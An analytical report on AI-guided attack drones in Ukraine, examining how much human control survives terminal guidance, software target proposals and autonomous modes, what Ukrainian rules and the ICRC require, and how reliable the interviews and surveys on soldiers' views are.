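Nearly all the soldiers and officials who speak publicly about these drones say that a human decides what to attack, whatever they think of greater autonomy. Soldiers said so again in *Ucraina testează drone bazate pe IA* (Radio Europa Liberă, October 2026), a report on drones that find, follow and destroy targets. But a pilot who loses the link after locking a drone onto a target can no longer change that decision. Whether the earlier choice still counts as control depends partly on how long the drone flies alone and partly on how precisely someone chose the target.

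### How long nobody can call off the attack

The New York Times gives the top airspeed of small attack quadcopters as 70 miles an hour, or about 31 metres a second. If the link fails as soon as the pilot locks the target, the time without a possible abort is

t = d / (v − u),

where d is the distance to the target, v is the drone's speed and u is the speed at which the target moves away. For a stationary target, a lock at 500 metres leaves about 16 seconds and a lock at 2,000 metres about 64. If the target is a truck driving away at 40 kilometres an hour, the times rise to about 25 and 99 seconds.

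| Distance at which the link fails | Time without an abort, stationary target | How far a person could walk in that time | How far a car at 40 km/h could drive in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 16 seconds | 22 m | 180 m |
| 2,000 m | 64 seconds | 90 m | 710 m |

The link often lasts longer than this. If a jammer cuts it 300 metres from a stationary target, the drone flies without the pilot's control for about 10 seconds, whether the pilot locked on at 500 metres or 2,000. A pilot who locked on at 2,000 metres has 54 seconds before the link fails to watch the approach and cancel, compared with six seconds for one who locked on at 500. A longer lock range therefore reduces human control only where the link fails early.

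Sixteen seconds is long enough for somebody to walk out of a house and reach a truck parked outside. In 64 seconds a moving truck could leave an open road and enter a village, and the software would follow it there. A civilian car could pull up beside the truck, or the soldiers in it could get out and raise their hands. A pilot with a working link could cancel the attack in any of these cases.

The drone flies alone for only a small part of the mission. The flight to the final approach often takes more than 20 minutes, according to The New York Times, so 16 seconds of flying alone is little more than 1 per cent of that time, and 64 seconds is about 5 per cent. But the pilot gets the best view in the last seconds. A pilot who loses the picture at 500 metres, when a car is only a few pixels wide on a cheap camera, never gets the closer view that might have shown a family inside.

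No one has published a count of how often pilots with a working link call off an attack in the last minute. Units that fly fibre-optic drones could provide one, since their pilots keep video and control until impact. Terminal guidance removes little human control if those pilots almost never turn away, but a good deal if they do so in one attack out of 20.

### Approving an attack and being able to stop it

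The Cipher Brief describes three arrangements often mentioned in this debate. With a "human in the loop", a weapon uses force only after a person has authorised it. With a "human on the loop", the weapon acts without authorisation, but a supervisor can override it. With the human "out of the loop", nobody authorises or supervises the attack. By these definitions, Lipa and Bober were in the loop when their Bumblebee hit the warehouse, because they had authorised the attack. They could not have stopped it, however.

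Bondar described a stricter standard to GZERO Media, saying the common view in the military was that "the human has to be able to intervene and stop" the weapon. A drone that has lost its link doesn't meet that standard, even if the pilot chose the target carefully. But Bondar was talking about drones that could find a target and decide to strike it, so the people she interviewed may not have meant to rule out drones locked onto a target by a pilot.

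Pilots who use terminal guidance seem to accept the looser standard. Andrii, who flies medium-range strike drones, told The New York Times that he had flown more than 100 missions in 2025 with software from the Ukrainian company X-Drone. He flew the drones to areas where reconnaissance had found a valuable target, then passed control to the software for the final attack. Lipa and Mex also chose their targets and let the software finish the attack. None of the three described the end of the flight as the machine's decision.

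Their position has a good precedent in older weapons. A howitzer shell can spend about a minute in the air on a long shot, and nobody can call it back. The Javelin anti-tank missile is a closer precedent, because the gunner locks it onto a tank's image and the missile then steers itself. Few people would say the missile chose the tank. A locked drone can also be more discriminating than a shell, since it follows a truck instead of hitting where the truck was expected to be.

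*Ukraine to Make Drone Videos Available for Training A.I. Models* (2026) reports that some supporters of AI targeting see no difference between releasing an autonomous drone against soldiers miles away and firing artillery at a distant target. Their argument is persuasive if someone has already chosen those soldiers, but much less so if the drone searches an area and attacks whatever it recognises, because it may hit people nobody knew were there. A landmine is a better comparison for that kind of drone, since the soldier who lays it chooses the place but not the victim. Most countries have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines, so the comparison doesn't help the supporters much.

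The comparison suggests that how well the person who launched the attack could foresee what the weapon would hit is a more useful test than whether the link is still working. A pilot who locks onto a military truck on an empty road can foresee this well, even a minute ahead. If the truck is approaching a village, the pilot still knows which truck the drone will hit but not who will be standing beside it.

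### When a tired crew approves what the software proposes

A person can also lose control in practice while the link works. If software finds the targets and a crew approves them all without really checking, the crew is in the loop but adds nothing to the decision.

The Cipher Brief raises this concern about Avengers, a Ukrainian AI platform that analyses video from drones and cameras. Avengers can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week and sends the results to Delta, the military's command-and-control system. People still check the targets and decide which ones to use scarce munitions on, and Avengers doesn't fire anything itself. The Cipher Brief asks when exhausted analysts and commanders begin to "rubber-stamp" recommendations they can no longer evaluate.

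The weekly total averages one detection every 50 seconds, day and night. If an analyst needed two minutes to check each, the work would take 400 hours a week, which ten people could do in 40-hour weeks. The Ukrainian military could find ten analysts, since it has around a million people, according to Hunder (2026) in *Ukraine’s defense AI chief predicts ‘new paradigm’ of warfare*.

However, detections are unlikely to arrive evenly. If 200 reached a headquarters in an hour and two people on duty divided them, they would have 36 seconds for each. People choosing which targets to attack would also need more information than people confirming that an object is a tank. The Cipher Brief says rubber-stamping has already occurred in other conflicts, including Gaza, but gives no example from Ukraine.

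Andrew Hoskins of the University of Edinburgh thinks the problem is much more general. He told UNITED24 Media that human-in-the-loop was "a nonsensical argument", because operators almost always face pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. He argued that everyone is happy when an operator agrees with the software and it is right, but that nothing changes when an operator disagrees and later proves to be right.

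Ukrainian crews have reasons to resist that pressure. Rejecting a false target saves a drone and perhaps a Ukrainian soldier. Volkov, the drone commander who said recognition software could mistake a shiny puddle for a vehicle, is unlikely to trust every box it draws. But Hoskins's objection may become stronger as the software improves, because a crew that sees a mistake once a month instead of every hour may stop checking and miss it.

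To test whether a crew is exercising control, the military could slip known decoys into the list of proposals during training and count how many the crew rejects. The crew's approval rate would be less informative and would not be enough to tell. The Cipher Brief recommends treating approval rates near 100 per cent under heavy load as a warning, but if 98 out of 100 proposals are correct, a careful crew should approve 98 of them.

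Software may also make crews less tired. CSIS reports that automatic recognition eases the burden on frontline personnel, who no longer have to search every minute of video themselves. A rested pilot may judge proposed targets better than one who has watched video all night. Soldiers who use the Bumblebee generally regard approving a marked target as a human decision. Danylo, who accepts AI help only after a person has identified the threat, would presumably not consider that approval enough.

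### When the software chooses because the link has failed

X-Drone has developed quadcopters that can attack Russian soldiers with or without a human in the loop. The company's founder, who asked The New York Times not to name him, said the software can select a target while a remote pilot watches and can abort the attack. He said the drones could hunt alone if communications fail. The newspaper could not establish whether this was already happening.

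This differs from terminal guidance even before the link fails, because the software selects the target first and the pilot can only veto it. In The Cipher Brief's terms, the pilot is "on the loop" while the radio works and "out of the loop" when it stops.

Roman Svitan, the flight instructor who commented on the reported Bakhmut test, told Komersant about similar software. He said it switches on well past the point from which the drone could return, because the mission uses almost all of the drone's energy.

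Engineers could program the drone to disarm itself if it cannot come home, or the crew could give it a fixed target, such as an empty bridge, to hit if the link fails. Letting it search for a target may seem better than letting it crash, but it is not the only alternative to a crash.

Treating the mode as a backup also understates how often software would choose the target. Whether a person or the software chooses depends on Russian jammers, which the Ukrainian commander doesn't control. In Jajcay's record of his own FPV team, enemy jamming brought down the drone in 31 per cent of sorties. With this software on board, some of those drones would have gone on to choose their own targets, and near a strong jammer most of them might. A commander who sends a drone there can expect the software to choose the target, so calling the mode an emergency measure is misleading.

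X-Drone's long-range weapons are a more difficult case. Its software helps a drone reach a distant area, such as a seaport, then finds and attacks a particular type of object, such as a fuel tank or a warship. "Now we train on an oil tank and it hits," the founder said. No pilot marks the tank on a screen, but somebody chose it before launch, and the tank will still be there hours later. If foresight is the test, that person may have more control than a pilot who locks onto a moving car a minute before impact.

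The founder also said his company was experimenting with facial recognition, which would let a drone identify and kill a specific person. A human using it would choose the victim more precisely than Lipa and Bober chose theirs. But if the link failed, no human could check whether the drone had found the right face.

No serving soldier has publicly said that a weapon is under human control if it picks its own human targets after losing its link. Ievlev welcomed the reported Bakhmut test but did not make that claim. The unnamed commander who discussed the test with InternetUA stressed that his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems. The founder and Svitan describe what the technology can do, but neither speaks for the crews who would launch it.

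### Interceptors that need no approval for each shot

The American directive on autonomous weapons permits supervised systems to select and engage targets when a defence has very little time. The Cipher Brief puts the Octopus interceptor, which needs no approval for each shot, in much the same category. A long-range attack drone flying at about 180 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in the ten seconds an operator might take to approve a shot. During a mass raid, an operator would have to make many such decisions at once.

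Octopus and X-Drone's quadcopters divide the work in a similar way. People decide where the weapon operates and what kind of thing it may attack, and the software picks the individual target. Yet when Fedorenko, the drone commander, asked for machine guns that fire automatically at enemy drones, he didn't present this as giving up human control over killing. He and probably many others care more about whether a weapon might kill someone than about human approval of each shot.

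That distinction is reasonable, provided the interceptor attacks only drones. Ukrainian drones and helicopters fly in the same airspace, and wreckage can fall on people below. Commanders can reduce the danger by setting zones and times in which no friendly aircraft fly, and by keeping a supervisor who can shut the system down. Their control then comes mostly from decisions they make before the raid.

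| Situation | Who picks the particular target | Who can stop the attack | Whether soldiers treat it as human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone locked onto a vehicle | The pilot | The pilot, until the link fails | Generally yes |
| Software that proposes targets | Software suggests, a person approves | The crew, while it has a link | Generally yes, though some want a person to identify the target first |
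| Software that selects targets after losing the link | Software | Nobody | No serving soldier has publicly said so |
| Interceptor without approval for each shot | Software, within limits people set | A supervisor, if there is time | Soldiers seldom discuss it, and some want similar systems |

### What Ukraine's rules require

UNITED24 Media's August article seems to contradict itself. It reports that the Ministry of Defence bans full autonomy and wants a person to check the target late in the attack, but also that Ukraine has no official policy on autonomous weapons.

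Small Wars Journal describes the ban differently, reporting that Ukraine prohibits AI during the final stage of interception. That cannot be the rule for all drones, because OECD's *Ukraine Tests and Deploys AI-Guided Autonomous Drones in Military Operations* (2026) records that the ministry's September trial led to recommendations to buy AI systems, and those systems are meant to guide drones through the final stage. A requirement for a person to verify the target fits the evidence better. If that requirement covers interceptors, though, Octopus could not lawfully use the mode that The Cipher Brief describes without an exception.

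As far as is publicly known, the ministry has not published an order containing the ban. The closest available text is *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a booklet of guidelines from Geneva Call, a humanitarian organisation that teaches the laws of war to armed groups and forces. It has considerable authority because two of its four authors are legal officers in the command of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, and the Ministry of Defence's legal department advised the authors. But the booklet only recommends its contents to soldiers "for study and application", and it also states that the armed forces lack clear regulations on using unmanned systems.

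That largely resolves the contradiction. Ukraine has a principle of human approval, which Hunder also reports, and the ministry appears to enforce it through internal rules. But Ukraine has no public framework that defines the principle or covers what happens when a link fails. Bondar had similarly told GZERO Media that there was a common vision but no formal strategy or document. A minister could therefore probably relax the restriction without asking parliament or telling the public.

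The guidelines define an autonomous system as one that, once activated, can detect, identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. They require "meaningful human control" over both the choice of target and the moment of attack. If the system loses communication, it should switch to a safe mode, such as returning to base, shutting down or neutralising itself.

X-Drone's hunting mode, as its founder describes it, and the software Svitan describes would both do the opposite. The guidelines therefore don't support calling either one human control.

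A drone with only target lock falls outside the definition, because the pilot selects the target. This matters to crews because if the safe-mode rule applied to such drones, Lipa's Bumblebee would have turned back or disarmed itself when the signal failed, and terminal guidance would be useless against jamming.

Other parts of the booklet apply to every unmanned system and are harder to follow with a locked drone. The crew should maintain "real-time situational awareness" during an attack so that it can suspend the strike if civilians are at risk, and it must cancel the strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. A pilot with a blank screen may never learn that anything has changed. A surveillance drone overhead could show the pilot a civilian bus, but the pilot would still have no way to stop the attack.

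Crews can still respect the purpose of these rules by deciding more carefully when to lock. The booklet recommends confirming a target through two independent sources where feasible, and checking for civilians and protected buildings before launch. A crew could also refuse to lock at 2,000 metres near a village but agree to lock at that distance on an empty supply road. The guidelines set no maximum time or distance for flight without a link. A limit of, say, 15 seconds near civilians would be easier to follow than a general duty to stay aware.

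It is unclear how many pilots know the guidelines. Swissinfo's *How Ukraine’s army is learning to protect civilians* reports that Geneva Call had reached around 5,000 fighters, about half a per cent of the military, including drone pilots. The defence ministry has also promised to train its soldiers in the laws of war, so others may learn the same principles from that training.

Officials have been inconsistent about where the policy is heading. In a submission to the United Nations, Ukraine listed fully autonomous weapons and the loss of human control over critical military processes among the risks of military AI. But dev.ua's *The Ministry of Defense is betting on creating fully autonomous systems* reports that Valery Churkin, a deputy defence minister, set out plans for systems that make their own decisions. Tsvok, who heads the ministry's AI centre, told Hunder that AI could eventually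 outpace humans, which would make it harder to keep requiring human approval.

### The Red Cross and the United Nations

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would bind every country to limits on autonomous weapons. Georgia Hinds, an ICRC legal adviser, called for a binding agreement by 2026 that would prohibit some of these weapons and restrict others, according to Swissinfo's *‘We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons’*. She told UNITED24 Media, "There's a need, clearly, for clarity."

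In 2021, the ICRC defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so the user doesn't know exactly what it will strike or when. It proposed banning such weapons if they target people or if their effects are too unpredictable. For the rest, it proposed limiting the types of target, the area and the duration, and requiring human supervision with time to intervene. X-Drone's hunting mode would be illegal under these rules, while an interceptor could be lawful with a supervisor. A drone locked onto a particular truck would probably not count as an autonomous weapon.

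Governments missed the ICRC's deadline. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that on 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028, but did not commit to making it binding. By the middle of the conference, 98 countries had backed a binding agreement, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Opposition from the United States, Russia, Israel and other arms producers weakened the text, according to CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

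The talks work by consensus, so Russia can block any rule that would restrict its own drones. If negotiators adopt a definition like the ICRC's, the treaty will mainly govern weapons that select their own targets. Ukraine would still have to decide how long a locked drone may fly when its pilot has no way to call it off.

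## What the interviews can and cannot show

The opinions on AI weapons described so far come from about 20 people in a Ukrainian military of around a million. That is enough to establish some facts about the weapons. Michael, Volkov, Bohdan and the officer from the Unmanned Systems Forces served in different units, and their accounts span about 13 months. All four described software that missed targets or struggled with cluttered or uneven ground, and they are unlikely to have invented the same sort of fault. But nobody chose them to represent other soldiers, so their complaints don't show how common distrust of the software is.

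Even a random sample of 20 soldiers would be an imprecise guide to views across the military. If half of them wanted a human to make every final decision, the true share in the military could plausibly be anywhere from about 28 to 72 per cent. A view held by one soldier in ten would be missing from such a sample about 12 per cent of the time. Few serving soldiers have publicly asked for weapons that choose human targets, which is only weak evidence that few want them.

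### Who took part

C. J. Chivers made visits over 18 months for The New York Times' article on AI drones. His account is unusually useful because it follows attacks step by step, letting readers compare what crews think with what they did. Its soldiers include Lipa, Bober, the captain and Serhii, all from the Khartia brigade, and Andrii, who flies medium-range strike drones. The article also relies on company founders and test pilots.

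Euromaidan Press quotes six of the people it interviewed for its April 2026 article: two programmers who work for the National Guard, two company heads, a researcher on Russia and the anonymous officer. The article doesn't identify any of the six as a frontline pilot. They are well placed to say what the technology can do, but less well placed to say what crews think of it.

Bondar's study for CSIS draws on a larger set of interviews, numbering in the dozens, but her description of them doesn't show how many were with pilots. She reports that a diverse group of military and industry officials repeatedly named the same goal of taking soldiers out of direct combat. Their agreement is some evidence that the goal is widely shared, but companies that sell unmanned systems were unlikely to disagree. Nover notes that Bondar had also advised the Ukrainian government on defence and innovation. This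 probably helped her reach senior people, whose views may differ from those of crews.

Two academic studies give more detail about their samples. *Ukraine's Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025), written for LSE IDEAS, a think tank at the London School of Economics, draws on interviews with 12 people in Kyiv in the third quarter of 2024. Only two were in the military, a senior army commander and a non-commissioned officer who flew FPV drones in combat. Two civilian volunteers also flew missions. The other eight, three of them veterans, were instructors, administrators, advisers, a military expert and an entrepreneur. Matlack, Schwartz and Gill made their first contacts through the university's networks and acknowledge that this approach has shortcomings. They leave AI to future research, so their interviews deal more with how drone units find money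 and recruits than with autonomy.

The other study, Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare*, is a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre. Molloy says she draws heavily on interviews with Ukrainian operators, but 16 of her 27 participants were Australian. Fifteen of the 27 worked in industry, which included some drone operators as well as manufacturers, and five worked in defence. At least one was a Ukrainian soldier from Madiar's Birds. Molloy warns readers not to treat the participants' views as universal or definitive.

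The plainest call for full autonomy in her paper, a passage beginning "We must invest in full autonomy", appears twice in almost the same words. The paper attributes it once to participant 25 and once to participant 6, who elsewhere mentions "the platforms that we make". A reader counting quotations would find two supporters of full autonomy, but there may be only one, and that person may be a manufacturer.

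| Source | Interviews | Who took part | Serving Ukrainian soldiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Visits over 18 months, published in 2025 | Crews, company founders, test pilots, a campaigner | At least five |
| Euromaidan Press | More than a dozen, published in April 2026 | Developers, drone makers, military insiders, analysts | At least one |
| CSIS | "Dozens", published in 2025 | Military officials and manufacturers | Unknown |
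| Matlack and colleagues | 12, in the third quarter of 2024 | Mostly civilians who support drone units | Two |
| Molloy | 27, finished by June 2024 | 16 Australians and 11 Ukrainians | At least one |

The two academic studies are also dated. Molloy puts the innovation cycle at between a week and about three months. Her interviews ended around the time crews were losing interest in the cheap guidance kits of 2024, long before target lock became an ordinary tool. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* has since updated her analysis.

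### Why reporters keep meeting the same units

Volkov also serves in Khartia, so five of the roughly 20 speakers come from one brigade. A brigade has a few thousand people, well under 1 per cent of the military. Reporters visited Khartia to see the Bumblebee, so foreign readers know its soldiers' opinions far better than those of soldiers in a brigade with older equipment.

Ukrainian units have good reasons to seek publicity. The FPV pilot whom Matlack and colleagues call "Oscar" told them that "we all do our part to get money and recruit manpower". Since October 2024, frontline brigade commanders have been able to recruit directly for their units. The Third Assault Brigade, where Zinkevych commands ground robots, runs its own drone school, and its advertising attracts hundreds of applications a month. A unit known for modern weapons can attract recruits and donations more easily, and manufacturers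 want such units to test their products.

Publicity can also make drones look more effective than they are. According to Molloy, Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, the first commander of the Unmanned Systems Forces, said that social media was full of successful FPV strikes but that this success "isn't replicated across the entire front". A volunteer who flies reconnaissance drones told Matlack and colleagues that some sectors were "easy mode" and others "hard mode", and that outdated drones still worked in the easier ones. A pilot's honest account of what works may therefore be wrong for a crew in another sector.

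It is hard to say whether this makes the testimony too favourable to AI or too critical of it. A prominent brigade gets better drones and more help from developers, so its soldiers may see the software at its best. But it probably has better pilots, who gain less from terminal guidance. Soldiers in an ordinary unit might therefore be more enthusiastic than those in Typhoon or Khartia if their modules worked, and more hostile if nobody had configured them properly.

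### Demonstrations and call signs

A manufacturer that arranges a demonstration chooses the pilot, the place and the target. The Fourth Law asked NPR not to reveal the location of its test or its staff's identities. Readers cannot ask "Professor" whether he has flown the drone in combat, or how often it failed on other days.

Call signs make it harder to tell soldiers from company employees, because both use them. A reader who sees only "Stab" or "Jack" depends on the journalist to explain who the man works for. Outsiders usually can't check his record either, or tell whether two articles quote the same person.

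Still, without anonymity, interviewees would often say nothing. Matlack and colleagues point out that Russia tries to kill the people they interviewed. Anonymity can also make speakers more candid. The officer who told Euromaidan Press that "our training models are not good right now" spoke on condition of anonymity, and he might not have criticised his own side's software under his own name.

### What speakers have reason to leave out

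Security rules limit what interviewees can discuss, as well as the use of their names. Matlack and colleagues excluded long-range drones from their study because secrecy prevented any detailed discussion with the people involved. Crews therefore say least about some of the weapons that raise the hardest questions, such as X-Drone's long-range drones.

Gatopoulos and Arhirova report that Ukraine is also seeking funds from Western allies and Gulf states, and is opening its battlefield data to partners. This gives Ukrainian officials a reason to stress human control when they speak to the foreign press, while manufacturers have a reason to stress autonomy because it makes their products sound advanced. Matlack and colleagues cite an estimate that investment in Ukrainian defence start-ups rose from $5 million in 2023 to $50 million in 2024. These pressures could lead two people to describe the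 same drone very differently without either lying.

A serving pilot who told a reporter that machines should choose whom to kill would also be publicly contradicting Ukraine's stated policy. Zinkevych and others may well believe what they say about the final decision, and Zinkevych gives detailed reasons. But soldiers who disagree with him have more to lose by speaking, so they are probably underrepresented in published interviews. Complaining that the software misses targets carries less of this risk, and several commanders have done so under their own names.

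### The infantry nobody asks

Judging by the published descriptions, none of the roughly 20 speakers was serving as an infantry soldier at the time, although Zinkevych had led an assault group before he moved to robots. Most were pilots, navigators or commanders of drone units. Reporters have good reason to ask them because they use the software and can explain it.

A drone crew usually works some distance behind the soldiers who would suffer if a drone confused the two armies. The crew might see such mistakes as an error rate to reduce, while the infantry would have to decide whether to advance under those drones.

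Infantry soldiers wouldn't necessarily be more cautious than pilots. A dozen fighters who hold several kilometres of front depend on drones to stop an assault, and may fear a jammed drone more than one with badly trained AI. They might accept machine target selection well beyond their own positions but reject it near them. Interviews with pilots can't show what infantry soldiers think.

### Polling the soldiers

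No published survey, in Ukrainian or English, appears to have asked Ukrainian service members about AI targeting or autonomous weapons. The Ukrainian Legal Advisory Group, an NGO, and the polling company Rating did survey 660 active service members in July and August 2024 on another sensitive subject, justice and the Rome Statute (the treaty that established the International Criminal Court).

Some members of parliament had claimed that soldiers were worried about ratifying the Rome Statute, but a survey found strong support for it in the military, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian military strongly supports Rome Statute ratification, new survey reveals* (2024). Politicians can evidently misjudge soldiers' views, and officials who say what the military thinks about AI could do the same.

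The state can also reach far more people. Army+, the defence ministry's app for service members, ran its first survey from 8 to 15 August 2024 and received 17,265 responses. It asked three questions about training. Unmanned systems were the most popular subject, with 16 per cent, ahead of leadership with 12 and tactics with 11 (Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, *Kateryna Chernohorenko gives an overview of the survey results in Army+*). More than 36,000 people answered a later survey about basic training between 27 November and 10 December 2025 (Shevko, 2026, *Ukrainian service members want changes to basic training program*).

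Frontline units do use the app. Service members filed more than a million reports through it in 2025, and the 95th Air Assault Brigade and the 47th Mechanized Brigade each filed over 22,000, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Army+ in 2025*. Soldiers are also willing to give the state unwelcome answers through it. In the later survey, nearly 23 per cent said they were rather or completely dissatisfied with their basic training.

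The 16 per cent figure doesn't measure soldiers' views on autonomy, though. A soldier might choose a course on unmanned systems to fly an ordinary FPV drone, repair robots or get a safer job. The ministry's published totals also don't separate drone crews from infantry, or frontline soldiers from those in the rear.

Size doesn't make such a survey representative either. More than 150,000 people had registered with Army+ by about the time the results appeared, according to Ryabokon's *Survey in Army+*, so roughly one user in nine responded. Suppose 60 per cent of respondents to a similar survey wanted a human to make every final decision. The true share among users could be anywhere from 7 per cent, if the eight-ninths who didn't respond all disagreed, to 95 per cent, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is likely, but the number of responses alone can't rule them out. Soldiers with little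 free time or a poor connection are probably the least likely to respond, and many of them are at the front.

A better survey would invite users at random, remind those who didn't respond, and record each person's job. About 400 responses each from infantry soldiers and drone crews would give a margin of error of roughly five percentage points for each group, if those who responded resembled those who didn't. The questions would have to avoid the word "autonomous", which Ukrainian soldiers often use for any unmanned system. They could instead describe situations in which a pilot marks a truck and then loses the picture, or a drone loses its link and chooses a soldier by itself.

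The ministry owns Army+, and soldiers also use it to file official reports, so some might doubt that their survey answers were anonymous, especially on a question about the ministry's own policy. Better sampling can't fix this. An outside pollster such as Rating would reach fewer soldiers, but they might answer more freely.

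## Whether the war has weakened reservations found in peacetime surveys

Soldiers in countries at peace tend to be wary of weapons that choose their own targets, and most of the Ukrainian soldiers who have spoken publicly about machine target selection sound much the same. Many Ukrainian crews speak approvingly of drones that finish an attack alone, but this is weak evidence that the war has weakened such reservations, because these are mostly not the weapons that peacetime soldiers are wary of.

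### The peacetime baseline

Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, report an early 2019 survey of more than 800 Australian officer cadets, nearly all aged 18 to 24. The cadets said how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team that included robots, for each of four levels of robot independence.

Only 3 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling when a human operator controlled every function. When the robot stayed under human control but could perform some preprogrammed functions alone, 6 per cent were unwilling to some degree and 7 per cent were unsure, leaving about 87 per cent at least somewhat willing. That share fell to 52 per cent when the robot could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within set areas.

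About 47 per cent of the cadets would not deploy alongside the most independent robot, which could use force without any human control. Only 13 per cent were fully willing, and the rest were unsure or somewhat willing. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy alongside it, but their figures are 42 per cent for the navy, 48 per cent for the army and 50 per cent for the air force. The overall share is the average of these, weighted by group size.

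The cadets cared most about whether the robots would work properly. Some 86 per cent rated accuracy in targeting and identification as an important risk, compared with 83 per cent for safety, three-quarters for losing human control and 59 per cent for accountability. Bondar heard something similar in the Ukrainian military, where people worried more about false positives than about ethics.

In Estonia, a research group interviewed 14 officers, two non-commissioned officers and two civil servants between July and September 2021, a few months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Pekarev (2024), in *Military AI and autonomous weapon systems*, found that nearly all doubted a machine could reliably tell fighters from civilians. Many also believed people must make life-and-death decisions. Ethics was not a central concern in the interviews, though Pekarev thinks the questions may have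 failed to draw it out. Interviewees who had worked with unmanned systems were more optimistic than the others.

American officers were cautious too. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko ran an experiment in October 2023 with officers preparing for senior posts at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. He used a conjoint design, randomly varying details in the descriptions the officers judged to see which ones changed their answers. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify* (2024), he wrote that service members questioned the merits of fighting alongside AI in an imagined war with a near-equal opponent. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was and how it was regulated.

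The American result is useful because the officers answered with a major war in mind and still did not trust the machines. However, none of them had just lost a drone to jamming, so their answers may not reflect the views of soldiers who have.

### Why the answers are hard to compare

The surveys are hard to compare with the Ukrainian pilots' accounts, mainly because the two concern different levels of autonomy. Surveys tend to ask about robots in general or about machine target selection. Mex, Lipa and most of the other pilots who praise the software were describing terminal guidance towards a target they had chosen.

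The Australian survey allows a rough estimate of how peacetime soldiers would view a drone with terminal guidance. Such a drone fits somewhere between the survey's robot that performs some functions alone and the one that makes preprogrammed decisions about force. It is more like the former because the pilot picks the target, but nobody can control it after the link fails, which neither description quite covers. If the cadets had judged it somewhere between the two, between 52 and 87 per cent would have been willing to deploy beside it. Most soldiers in a peacetime army would then have accepted it, so the war isn't needed to explain its acceptance in Ukraine.

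The correction is only approximate because the cadets were thinking about serving next to the robot. A pilot who attacks a truck 20 kilometres away is in little danger if the drone picks the wrong vehicle. Ukrainian infantry are closer to the situation the cadets had in mind, but reporters have hardly recorded the infantry's views.

Wording also makes it hard to compare peacetime surveys with Ukrainian soldiers' views. The Estonian researchers deliberately left "AI" and "autonomy" undefined and encouraged people to treat them as synonyms, so an officer who distrusted autonomy might have been thinking of a robot that hunts people or of one that drives itself along a road. Lushenko's experiment concerned AI for strategic-level decisions, which are very different from a drone pilot's decision to target a truck. Ukrainian soldiers often use "autonomous" for anything without a crew on board, so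 even an identical question could mean something different to them.

Even a survey of Ukrainian soldiers from before 2022 would not be a true peacetime baseline, because Ukraine had been fighting in its east since 2014. Ukrainian pilots and Australian cadets differ in nationality, age, rank and job as well as in their experience of war, so differences between their views may not be due to the war.

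### Ukrainian testimony by date

A better approach is to compare Ukrainians' views at different times, separately for each level of autonomy. For terminal guidance, this is possible only from 2024, because few crews had the software before then.

The first sign of strong demand is from November 2024, when Reuters reported in The Christian Science Monitor's *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat* that automated drones were in high demand among soldiers who wanted to beat jamming. The article quotes officials, an analyst and a manufacturer, but no soldiers. The most recent statement by a senior commander is from September 2026. 24 Kanal's *Autonomy without control* (2026) reports that Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, called autonomous drones a "plague of the third millennium" and warned that humanity was gradually losing control over AI in combat.

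| Grade of autonomy | Date | Speaker | View |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal guidance | November 2024 | Soldiers in general, according to Reuters | High demand |
| Terminal guidance | March 2025 | Michael, Typhoon unit | Results "quite inconclusive", but useful on roads |
| Terminal guidance | September 2025 | Bohdan, 110th Brigade | "Raw, unfinished tech" |
| Terminal guidance | November 2025 | Mex, 58th Brigade | Could not have hit a distant target without it |
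| Target recognition | September 2025 | Volkov, Khartia Brigade | Trees and puddles confuse it |
| Target recognition | April 2026 | Officer of the Unmanned Systems Forces | Misses targets that pilots can spot |
| Target recognition | October 2026 | Unnamed speaker quoted by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko | "Super" |
| Machine target selection | 2025 | Danylo and Vasyl | People must stay involved; algorithms should not be trusted with lives |
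| Machine target selection | December 2025 | Zinkevych, Third Assault Brigade | AI should not make its own decisions |
| Machine target selection | April 2026 | Zinkevych | A human must always make the final decision |
| Machine target selection | June 2026 | Ievlev | Welcomed the reported test near Bakhmut |
| Machine target selection | September 2026 | Brovdi | A "plague" |

Opinions of terminal guidance do seem to have improved. NORDA Dynamics had sold a little over 15,000 copies of its targeting software by late 2024, and by the end of 2025 it had supplied more than 50,000 modules to frontline units. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but the growth is large enough to suggest that many units found the product worth having. However, the doubters had complained about the technology's performance, and none of them said that a drone should not finish an attack on a target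 the pilot had chosen. Better software would therefore explain the improvement in opinion without any change in moral views.

Too few people comment on target recognition to show a trend. The only warm praise comes from a speaker whose name and role are unknown, and the argument is again about how well the software identifies targets.

The soldiers' statements show no sign of growing acceptance of machine target selection. Ievlev is the only serving soldier who publicly welcomed the reported test, and his reasons would also apply to drones that people fly. Brovdi, who commands every drone unit in the Unmanned Systems Forces, gave his warning three months later. The few soldiers in the table can't represent the whole military, but if the war were steadily weakening this reservation, later statements would probably be more accepting than earlier ones.

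### People and units who spoke more than once

While he still led the regiment named after him, Brovdi (better known by his call sign, Madiar) said that AI and fibre optics were both fairly limited but would spread in time. He sounded untroubled then, but by September 2026 he was warning about a loss of human control.

He may have held both opinions all along, since the earlier comment was about useful equipment for his pilots and the later one was about drones that no longer need a pilot. If his view did change, his reservations grew as the technology improved.

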